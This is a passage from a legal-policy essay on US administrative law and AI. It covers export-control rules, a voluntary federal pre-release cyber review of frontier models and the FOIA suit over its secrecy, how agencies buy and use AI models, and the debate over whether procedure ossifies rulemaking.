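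This reasoning is persuasive, but it had little practical effect. GAO cannot compel an agency to act, and BIS had not submitted the press release to Congress when Pillsbury analysed the decision. Exporters had to assess their own risk because the rule was still law. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a later administration could in theory penalise a company for relying on the press release.

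BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after announcing the repeal, in its interim final rule on remote access to chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that nobody ever enforced the Diffusion Rule. The repeal removed the control on model weights, but BIS kept parts of the old rule, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment on the new rule, which is already in force.

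BIS has issued other rules without prior comment. In September 2025 it issued an interim final rule extending export restrictions to the affiliates of companies on its lists, and in November it suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 2027 and cites the export control statute as authority for acting without prior comment. Exporters can respond to each of these rules only after BIS has changed their obligations.

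### When the regulated companies hold the evidence

Developers could dominate the comments on a threshold rule for AI with claims that nobody else can check. The companies the rule would cover know how their models perform, what testing costs and which safeguards fail, while university researchers and civic groups usually know only what these companies have published. An agency worried about a lawsuit would have good reason to accommodate the developers.

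One reply is that the proposal would force Commerce to publish trial results that outsiders could not otherwise see. A developer who thought the threshold was too low would then have to explain what was wrong with the trial, ideally with results of its own, because an agency can give little weight to an unsupported assertion. Rivals could respond, and companies do not always agree. On the Diffusion Rule, for example, Anthropic defended controls that the chip industry and other AI developers opposed.

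The reply is only partly right, because the duty to disclose falls on the agency, not the companies. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, but commenting is voluntary, so a developer that has found its model to be more dangerous than Commerce believes can stay silent. Developers can also submit their most important evidence in confidence. For the November 2026 rule, BIS asks anyone who does this to justify the secrecy and file a public version, but that version may give rivals and researchers only a conclusion, without the numbers behind it. Where companies share an interest, as they might in keeping testing short, rivals have no reason to contradict one another.

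Commerce could do more by gathering evidence before making a proposal. If it tested models itself, or if Congress gave it the power to demand test results from every developer, it could publish combined figures without revealing any company's secrets. Outsiders could then compare a developer's comment with data from the whole industry.

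## Guidance and voluntary frameworks that work like rules

Commerce might need years to turn a hacking benchmark into a binding testing rule. In June 2026 President Trump chose a quicker method for frontier models by telling agencies to design a voluntary review for developers. The government has since refused to publish the review's terms. Courts have long had a test for whether a supposedly voluntary policy is really a rule that needed notice and comment, but they developed it for publicly available documents.

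### Why agencies prefer guidance

Officials can issue or revise guidance in weeks. They need not publish their evidence or answer objections, and a company that dislikes the result often has no final agency action to challenge. Companies frequently ask for guidance too, because they want to know the agency's view when planning a product.

Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people in agencies, industry and advocacy groups for a 2019 study of why companies follow non-binding guidance. The pressure to comply was strongest on companies that needed an agency's advance approval or dealt with the agency constantly. Officials were often inflexible without meaning to coerce anyone, because considering an exception takes staff time and granting one invites complaints of favouritism. Frontier developers are in a similar position, since several sell to the government and the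 Commerce Department can restrict their exports by letter.

### How courts tell guidance from a rule

The FDA once set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces in corn. The agency said the level only indicated when it was likely to go to court. Consumer groups sued because they thought the level was too high. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the level was a rule that the FDA had made without the required notice and comment. The agency had used the language of command and had told producers to obtain exceptions if they wanted to ship corn above the level, which would have been unnecessary if the level were not binding.

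*Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000) concerned a document telling state officials to demand more pollution monitoring in factories' air permits. The document's last paragraph said it was only guidance, but the court dismissed this as boilerplate. It held that a document is binding "for all practical purposes" if the agency treats it as controlling, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies to believe their permits will be rejected unless they comply.

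In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), the same court was much more willing to accept an agency's description of its own document. The EPA had recommended limits on dissolved salts in streams near Appalachian coal mines. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the most important factor was the document's actual legal effect. States and mining companies could ignore the recommendation, and the EPA could not enforce it. Companies might feel pressure to comply, but a company that was denied a permit could challenge the denial in court.

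The two EPA decisions are hard to apply together when a company has no legal duty to comply but good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. *Appalachian Power* favours that company, and the later case favours the agency. Four questions cover most of what the judges asked:

- Does the document command or recommend, and does the agency say that it is not binding?
- Does it draw a fixed line, or can officials still decide each case on its merits?
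- Can a company ignore it without losing a permit or a legal protection, or facing a penalty?
- Have officials treated it as binding, for instance by penalising companies that departed from it or making them ask for exceptions?

Since 2014 the third question has carried the most weight.

### Guidance before an approval

Guidance can be most powerful when a company cannot sell its product without permission. Manufacturers need the FDA's authorisation to sell a new e-cigarette, and must show that it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In guidance and public statements, the agency described the evidence it expected. It then rejected applications from two makers of flavoured e-liquids, mainly because they had not shown that their flavours did more for adult smokers than tobacco-flavoured products do. A federal appeals court in New Orleans accused the FDA of sending manufacturers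 on a "wild goose chase" by changing its requirements after they had applied.

In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of that criticism. It held that the FDA's refusals were consistent enough with its guidance, because the agency had never promised to accept weaker evidence, and that the agency could work out its standard while deciding applications. But the FDA had not read the companies' marketing plans after calling them critical, and the Court told the appeals court to reconsider whether that error mattered.

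If Congress required approval before a frontier model's release, a developer could follow the agency's guidance and still be turned down. The decision also gives agencies a reason to be vague, because it is hard to show that an agency changed its position if it committed to little. Still, the e-liquid companies received written refusals that they could challenge in court, while a developer in a voluntary review may never receive one.

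### Pressure without a document

Officials can also apply pressure by phone or in meetings. In 2018, after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

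The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An official may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into punishing someone's speech. Courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

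A First Amendment coercion claim doesn't require final agency action, or even an agency, so it could reach a White House official who calls a developer. But it protects only speech, so a developer would have to show that officials wanted to suppress what someone was saying, which is difficult if they were worried about a model's hacking ability. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. Even a successful claim may not bring compensation. When the NRA's case returned to the appeals court in 2025, the judges held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

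### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump had intended to sign a broader order on 21 May. He postponed it after reported calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, saying he disliked "certain aspects" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An earlier plan had included a 90-day review, according to a legal note on Mondaq. The administration had also considered making reviews mandatory (Roll Call, 2026, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*). Trump objected that regulation might cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

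Section 3 of the final text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to build the process: Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). It has four steps:

1. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
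2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can, for example, strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

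The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Trump set no limit on how long the partner stage can last, so a developer that follows every step could wait much longer than a month to sell its model to the public.

Section 3(c) disclaims any authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licence, but does not stop an agency from using other powers to the same end. Ten days later, Commerce used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

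The order left the details to the agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define a covered frontier model, and that voluntary review would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework on time, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August officials discussed it with several large technology companies in Washington. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to show it to anyone except companies that might participate. The day before, an official acknowledged to reporters that the framework was unclassified but said this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it.

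### The suit for the text

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the terms and names of participants, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the government's legal authority. It did not request the classified benchmark. It sued on 1 September, arguing in its complaint that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify" and that independent software developers had no evident way of becoming trusted partners.

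The government's first response, in mid-September, was 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records. On 30 October, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), replying for all four defendants, withheld every record it had found, despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

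The government did have to provide an index describing each record, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out its contents. The 30 records total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May, which the government identifies as the record covering its legal authority. The rest are 27 emails and one Commerce letter telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release.

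The government withholds the framework under exemptions for national security and confidential discussions within the executive branch, and under a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. It withholds the messages partly as confidential business information, because the partners' names come from customer lists that companies supplied.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. Foreign intelligence services could use a list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool to choose targets. Developers could easily train their models to do well on a published benchmark. Officials also described the framework as still evolving, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), and an agency that must publish each version may become reluctant to change it.

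These reasons do not easily cover the whole framework. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal that the benchmark might deserve classification but that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". More than two dozen organisations from left and right asked Trump to publish the framework, according to Semafor. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions. The Freedom of Information Act likewise requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. ONCD said that there was no such part, which is hard to believe of all seven pages because Trump had already published an outline of the process in his order.

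The exemptions also have legal weaknesses. ONCD now warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", although an official called the framework unclassified in August. That official may have been speaking loosely, and the government can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, but a judge is likely to ask when the classification happened. The 2015 law mainly protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, but the government wrote the framework itself.

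In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the protection for internal discussions does not cover a policy that an agency has adopted and is applying, because agencies could otherwise keep secret law. If the framework is only a draft, the exemption may fit, but officials would then be reviewing models under unfinished terms. Showing the text to AI companies would also make it hard to describe as internal. ONCD can also argue that presidential communications can stay confidential even after a decision, but in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that argument for a foreign aid directive that the White House had circulated widely among agencies.

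No court had ruled on the exemptions when Bot Mutiny published its account on 6 November.

### Does the framework bind developers?

The public evidence gives only partial answers to the four questions.

| Question | What is public | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Command or recommendation? | The order and the framework's title both call it voluntary | What the seven pages tell participants to do |
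| Fixed line or case by case? | The NSA sets a threshold on a classified benchmark | Whether officials can excuse a model that crosses it |
| Can a developer ignore it safely? | The order creates no penalty for refusing | Whether refusal affects contracts, export decisions or access for partners |
| Have officials treated it as binding? | Officials sent 28 messages about cleared partners between 25 June and 17 September | Whether any developer refused, and what happened next |

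On this evidence, the government has the stronger argument under *National Mining Association*. A developer that skips the review and releases its model breaks no law that anyone has identified. Protect Democracy's complaint names no developer that suffered for refusing to join. Developers also have their own reasons to take part, since the NSA knows more than they do about how hostile states break into computer systems. Before Trump signed the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the government early access to major models, as the Congressional Research Service noted. In late September, six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

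The argument that the framework is a binding rule rests on *Appalachian Power* and on what developers saw in June. By the time officials described the framework to them, Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had accepted limits on its own models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form", and the note on Mondaq predicted that participation would become nearly mandatory because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. But fear of another agency's powers is weaker evidence than a threat would be, and nobody has shown that officials linked the export controls to participation.

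The 28 messages may matter more. If a developer could give a covered model only to customers whom officials had cleared, the clearance worked like a permit. The APA defines a licence broadly, so each clearance might then count as an individual decision that needs legal authority and a rational explanation. But the index also fits a milder arrangement, in which companies sent in their customer lists and officials gave advice that the companies could reject. The messages began five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were already approving partners when they wrote the terms. This suggests that the seven pages may describe an existing practice and would not settle how it worked.

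Particular cases would show whether the framework is voluntary or works like a rule. An email telling a company to wait for permission would support the critics. So would evidence that a company dropped a customer whom officials had not cleared, or that officials held a model beyond the 30 days. A developer that released a covered model without review and kept its government contracts would be good evidence that the framework is voluntary.

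### Who could challenge it

A participating developer would have the clearest injury if officials delayed its release, but it has the least reason to sue because it will need their cooperation for its next model. A cybersecurity firm that officials left off the list could be a better plaintiff, because it would lose early access while its competitors had it and may have no other business with the government to protect. It would still have to show that officials, not the developer, had excluded it, and the government is withholding the messages that might prove this.

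Such a firm might at least have an agency to sue. Presidents' close advisers usually fall outside the APA, but Congress created ONCD by statute, and in March ONCD proposed its own rules for handling requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The proposal helps the firm's case but doesn't settle it, because that act covers more of the president's office than the APA does.

The firm could argue that no statute lets officials decide who may use a commercial AI model. It could also argue that the threshold and the selection criteria together form a rule that should have gone through public comment. The government would probably reply that the NSA was carrying out a military function, which is exempt from the comment requirement. That argument is stronger for choosing who will defend military networks than for controlling who can buy a commercial product.

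Some senators have tried to get an explanation without a lawsuit. In the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked the administration in August to provide, within 30 days, an unclassified account of its policy on limiting access to models. Outsiders may also be losing another source of information. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to the administration, Senator Ted Budd raised reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the government, to stop publishing its findings.

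Companies that officials have not briefed have one legal protection. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish their general policies in the Federal Register, and an agency may not use an unpublished policy against someone who had no actual notice of it. The companies at the August meeting probably had notice, but a smaller developer probably did not. This protection could matter more if the framework expands. Allen describes the framework as covering models whose developers keep the code private, but the Daily Signal reported in August that the administration was considering extending it to open models, which anyone can download. A developer of open models could then cross the NSA's threshold without knowing what officials expected. The government could not lawfully penalise that developer for ignoring the framework, but it could still send an export control letter.

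## When agencies adopt AI models for their own work

The government also deploys frontier models itself. Federal agencies' 2025 AI inventory lists 3,611 uses, 445 of which the agencies classed as high-impact, according to Caputo. An agency decided to buy or build each of these systems, usually without asking the public.

### Why buying a model needs no public comment

The rulemaking requirements in section 553 do not apply to matters relating to "agency management or personnel" or to "public property, loans, grants, benefits ...". If the Department of Veterans Affairs buys a chatbot for its staff, it does not have to publish a proposal or answer anyone's objections.

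The exemption is weaker when a tool changes how an agency treats the public. In 2010 the Transportation Security Administration made body scanners a main method of screening airline passengers without taking public comments, and argued that the change was a matter of internal procedure. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in 2011 because the machines produced images of passengers' unclothed bodies. The court told the agency to take comments but let it keep using the scanners, and the agency issued a final rule in 2016. A benefits agency that used a model to move some claims to the back of the queue could face a similar challenge.

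Procurement law has its own check, the bid protest. A company that loses a competition can ask GAO to review the award or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which applies the APA's arbitrary-and-capricious test. But only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest can protest. A rival developer could argue that the agency scored the competing models unfairly, but a person whose claim the winning model will handle cannot protest.

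A separate procurement statute requires agencies to publish for comment purchasing policies that would significantly affect contractors, except in urgent circumstances. It applies to standard contract terms, not to the choice of a particular model.

### The budget office's memoranda

Most of the controls on agencies' own use of AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. In April 2025, OMB issued two memos, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. In December 2025, it issued M-26-04, which implements an executive order that lets agencies buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". These roughly require a model to answer truthfully and not favour an ideology.

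M-25-21 sets its strictest requirements for high-impact uses, where the AI's output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor performance and provide meaningful opportunities for human intervention, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. An agency can waive these requirements for a particular use, but must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, so it would not have governed the Pentagon's use of Claude on classified networks.

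Each agency decides which of its uses are high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The definition allows that reading, since a recruiter who sees a model's assessment still makes the choice. But people often accept a system's recommendation without checking it, as Caputo points out, so a tool's assessment can determine who gets an interview even when a recruiter formally makes the choice.

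Outsiders have little means of enforcing the memoranda, which are instructions from one part of the executive branch to another. Courts seldom let the public sue over a breach of such instructions. Congress required the inventories by statute, however, so a plaintiff with standing would have a better argument against an agency that published none. Someone already challenging a decision might also cite a missing impact assessment as evidence that the agency had not considered the tool's errors.

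### The contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has tried to put AI requirements into contracts, which bind sellers. On 6 March 2026 it released a draft clause through its process for updating standing contracts with suppliers, which left little time for comment, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Industry objected to the clause's breadth, among other things, and GSA extended the comment deadline to 3 April.

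GSA published a revised draft in the Federal Register on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. Its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether formal rulemaking would follow. GSA then issued the final clause as a class deviation, an exception to its own purchasing regulations for a whole category of contracts. The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA has promised another comment period when it begins formal rulemaking.

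The clause changed considerably between June and October, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It no longer covers AI that contractors use only internally. GSA removed a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Subcontractors now have obligations only if they handle government data, a principle the chipmaker Nvidia had urged in its comments. GSA also adopted a definition of protected information about government use that closely resembles a test proposed by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University.

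Other changes favoured the government. The June draft let an agency suspend a model until the contractor had fixed its performance problems, but the final clause allows suspension "at any time". GSA also kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not know exactly what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to exclude companies whose content they disliked, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026).

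GSA had no duty under the APA to answer the comments, and it does not expect to publish a line-by-line account of its changes. Comments still influenced the clause, probably because GSA needs these companies to keep selling to the government. The public has no such leverage, though advocacy groups had also criticised the bias language that GSA cut.

### What the record must show when an agency relies on a model

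The contracts exemption covers buying a model, but if an agency then uses the model to make a rule or decide a case, it must still base the result on reasons it can show. Courts developed this principle for older computer models. In a 1981 case about emissions from coal-fired power plants, the D.C. Circuit let the Environmental Protection Agency rely on computer modelling but insisted that responsibility for the policy decision stay with "the agency rather than the computer". Agencies must explain a model's assumptions and method and defend them if challenged.

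Some officials have come close to reversing that division of responsibility. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, used SweetREX, a tool built mainly on Google's Gemini, to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform report in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* that staff had to justify any disagreement with the tool in writing.

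Suppose Commerce proposes the testing threshold described earlier, a score of 60 on a hacking benchmark, and receives 40,000 comments. About 400 make significant points and the rest are form letters. Commerce uses a model to separate them, and the model misfiles 200 of the 400 as form letters. It has sorted 99.5 percent of the comments correctly but missed half of the significant ones. Staff who read 1,000 comments chosen at random from the form-letter pile would find about five misfiled ones, enough to reveal the problem.

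Commerce's software might misfile a comment containing the developer's evidence that a model's score depends on how many attempts it gets. If Commerce never answers that point, a court could block the rule, as the Supreme Court blocked an EPA rule in *Ohio v. EPA*, even if Commerce had carefully documented its software. The sorting error would probably be harmless if another commenter made the same point and Commerce answered it.

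Commerce might also ask the model to draft the rule and its justification. The APA does not list what the record must then contain, but the duty to explain a method suggests four things:

| Record | If the model sorts comments | If the model drafts the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model, and the date of any update during the work | The version that produced each draft |
| Instructions | The categories, the prompts and who wrote them | The prompts, the documents supplied and any conclusion officials told it to reach |
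| Testing | The share of significant comments it missed | Checks that the evidence cited exists and supports the claims |
| Human review | Which comments staff read and how often they overruled the model | Who checked the reasoning, what they changed and who made the decision |

The instructions officials give an AI model matter most when they use it for drafting. Suppose officials chose a cutoff of 60 because they wanted to cover one company's model, which scores 61, and then asked a different model for a scientific justification. That model could write a persuasive one, but a court could reject it as contrived, as the Supreme Court did with the reason given for the census citizenship question.

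Agencies might not keep their AI prompts and outputs. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, advises that using an AI platform does not by itself create federal records. Whether a prompt or output becomes a record depends on factors such as whether officials rely on it to make a decision. Even then, it may be a "transitory" or "intermediary" record, which the agency can destroy when it no longer needs the record or has produced the next version.

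An agency could also argue that prompts belong with internal drafts and discussions, which courts usually leave out of the administrative record. That argument is stronger for a request to polish a paragraph than for the instructions an AI model followed to sort 40,000 comments, which are closer to the assumptions of a statistical model. An agency that deletes those instructions may find it hard to defend its method later.

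### Four proposals

In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Jordan Ascher and John Lewis of the legal policy group Governing for Impact start from the existing law on computer models. They argue that an agency must explain how it chose and prompted a language model, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable. They also argue that officials must deliberate themselves, and cite a DOGE plan that allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal to repeal a rule. The D.C. Circuit has warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" of comments may breach the duty to consider them, and Ascher and Lewis think relying on a model's summaries could also breach it.

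In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Gilbert Orbea and Emily Froude of the legal organisation Democracy Forward argue that courts should scrutinise agencies' use of AI more closely when Congress has left the agency to make broad value judgments, when AI drafts or analyses instead of retrieving information, and when the subject affects rights or safety. They compare summarising documents to using a search engine, and think that courts should sometimes reject AI drafting altogether.

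The Commerce example better fits Ascher and Lewis's concern on this point. An official can notice the faults in a bad draft by reading it, but cannot notice a comment they never received. Orbea and Froude's case against AI drafting also depends on their view that current models cannot weigh evidence and give reasons. Models have become much better at both, which weakens that argument but does not settle who is responsible for the policy.

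Goodwin and Salem argue that the way agencies buy most AI prevents them from telling whether a model relied on a factor Congress did not allow. Most purchases fall under Part 12 of the federal procurement regulations, which covers commercial products and generally gives the government the same terms as other customers, so an agency cannot insist on learning how a developer trained a model. Goodwin and Salem recommend that agencies buy such systems through the slower negotiations in Part 15.

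Negotiation would help agencies get audit rights and advance notice of updates. But training data reveals little about why a model gave a particular answer. An agency would learn more by changing one fact in a test case, such as an applicant's sex, and seeing whether the answer changed. GSA also obtained some of what Goodwin and Salem want without abandoning commercial buying. Its clause requires contractors to tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes a model's output significantly more biased, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance.

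Caputo's proposal is the most ambitious. Whenever an agency adopted an AI system that it would rely on in rulemaking or adjudication, it would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record. The Dossier would record:

- what the system does, and whether people review its output;
- what the agency knows about the data behind it;
- test results, including differences between groups and attempts to make the system fail;
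- plans for monitoring it, and a log of changes;
- what can be reconstructed about the reasons for individual outputs;
- which officials are responsible, and what limits the vendor has placed on disclosure.

If the system changed materially, the agency would have to update the Dossier, give notice and explain the likely effects. A disability agency might have to do this if a new version approved noticeably fewer claims, even though the regulation had not changed. If the agency had passed an independent audit, courts would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable, but a challenger could still prove a specific flaw.

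Caputo would reward good testing with more trust, while Orbea and Froude would have courts become more suspicious as a model's role grows. The audit rule creates better incentives, provided the auditors are competent and independent. Caputo acknowledges that the oversight bodies would need more technical capacity, and that the Dossier would become another layer of procedure if the cost of audits rose as fast as the complexity of the systems. Under *Vermont Yankee*, courts could not impose the Dossier, but Congress could require it or agencies could adopt it voluntarily.

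### The case that ordinary review is enough

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the existing test can handle AI. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, he describes asking ChatGPT where the Environmental Protection Agency should set its limit for ozone. ChatGPT recommended cutting the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60 and gave confident reasons. The agency could not lawfully rely on that answer alone. It would still have to study the health evidence, compare alternatives and explain its choice.

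Coglianese would let an agency justify using a tool for repeated tasks, such as sorting claims, by showing that it performs as intended. He thinks refusing to use a tool that had proved better than people would itself be arbitrary. A one-off policy choice has no track record to test, so the agency must do the ordinary analysis whatever the model recommends.

*Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes a hypothetical in which a model finds that drugs with three features are likely to harm children, and the FDA requires extra testing of them without knowing why the features matter. The note concludes that agencies can probably satisfy a court with data on a model's design, training and testing, but that such data will sometimes not give the public a real explanation. It recommends more scrutiny after a rule takes effect, when outsiders can compare the model's predictions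 with what happened.

Coglianese is right about rules that someone challenges, because a court can reject an invented study or an unanswered objection under existing doctrine. But ordinary review depends on a challenger with standing, a final decision and some sign of how the agency reached it. DOGE staff asked a language model which Veterans Affairs contracts were not "directly supporting patient care", and it marked contracts for critical safety equipment as candidates for cancellation. If the department had cancelled one of them, the supplier could have brought a contract claim, but a patient who relied on the equipment would probably have had no case and might never have learned that a model was involved.

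## Does procedure make regulation too slow?

Caputo's proposed Dossier would add another document to a process that many administrative lawyers already consider too slow. They argue that procedural duties and court review make rulemaking so slow and costly that agencies avoid it, a problem they call ossification. If they are right, a binding rule on frontier models might be out of date before it took effect, and officials would have a reason to rely on guidance, export letters and private requests instead.

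### The ossification thesis

The standard statement of the argument that procedure has ossified rulemaking is *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), by the law professor Thomas McGarity. McGarity thought that extra procedures, required analyses and outside reviews had by then removed much of rulemaking's advantage over deciding one case at a time. In a piece for the Center for Progressive Reform, he credits the word "ossification" to E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA.

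The argument that procedure makes regulation too slow starts with agencies' fear of losing in court. An agency that loses may have to repeat years of work, and officials cannot know in advance which comment or study a judge will focus on, so they try to cover everything. Records and explanations grow longer. The White House also reviews large rules, and Congress requires further analyses, including one of the effect on small businesses. Staff numbers do not keep pace, so each rule takes longer and the agency attempts fewer. Eventually officials turn to guidance and individual enforcement cases instead of rules.

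On this account, duties meant to give the public a say can reduce it. But McGarity objects mainly to what courts, presidents and Congress added to the APA. In Senate testimony, McGarity praised the basic process for letting people affected by a rule take part directly.

The best-known case study, Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), concerns the road safety agency whose cancelled airbag rule the Supreme Court considered in *State Farm*. Mashaw and Harfst argued that court defeats had pushed the agency from writing safety rules towards ordering recalls of defective cars, which judges upheld more readily but which did less for safety.

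Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, cites a finding that one agency took almost 20 years to issue a rule on a well-known hazard. He contrasts this with a board that Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. Courts could not review the board's decisions, and within five years it had taken the steps needed to cut explosions by 80 percent. The comparison is weaker than Pierce suggests, because the board had one narrow problem and nobody can tell how many of its rules a court would have rejected. Congress also required the board to state reasons for its actions, which is one of the duties the APA now imposes.

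### Bagley's case against procedure

Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, argues that procedure favours existing arrangements, and that its defenders exaggerate how far it makes agencies legitimate and stops the industries they regulate from capturing them. A few senior officials have to approve most of what an agency does, so even a small extra step can wait weeks for their attention. Delay gives opponents time to lobby, and an election or a change of appointees may end the project. About one in three court challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground, so agencies tend to soften or drop the rules that powerful companies are most likely to contest.

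Procedure also slows deregulation. Courts repeatedly blocked the first Trump administration from suspending Obama-era rules without following the required steps. The second administration planned to repeal the EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, finishing by September 2025. According to Capstone's *The Courts, the Calendar, and the Cost of Trump's Regulatory Ambition* (2026), the final rule did not reach the White House for review until 7 January 2026.

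Bagley replies that over time procedure still favors less government more than it protects existing rules. Officials can make a rule ineffective by not enforcing it, which involves almost no procedure, and rules that nobody updates become easier to repeal as the world changes. This reply is persuasive for frontier AI, which has few binding rules for procedure to protect.

Bagley also criticises courts for cancelling defective agency actions by reflex, but the dispute over Claude shows the risk of leaving such actions in force. If Judge Lin had kept the supply chain designation in place while the Pentagon tried again, Anthropic would have remained labelled a security risk because of a four-page memo. Bagley accepts that procedures have benefits and that nobody has good evidence about how most of them balance efficiency against rights and accountability. The argument has nevertheless become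 influential. According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank, writers who want government to build and deliver more, such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka, have adopted it.

### How long rules take

The ossification thesis predicts that agencies will issue fewer rules, take longer over each, abandon more proposals and use more guidance. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examined rulemaking at the Interior Department, which regulates subjects from mining to endangered species. They studied the 2,718 final rules that the department made through notice and comment on proposals from 1950 to 1990. They compared its proposals up to 1975 with later ones, because writers on ossification date the problem to the mid-1970s.

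Interior's annual output rose by more than half, and it still finished about 88 percent of its proposals, compared with 89 percent before. But the share of rules it finished within a year of proposing them fell from about 90 percent to 65 percent. In the later period the Fish and Wildlife Service, part of Interior, finished fewer than 60 percent of its endangered species rules within a year, which involve disputed science and strong political feeling, but nearly all its other rules.

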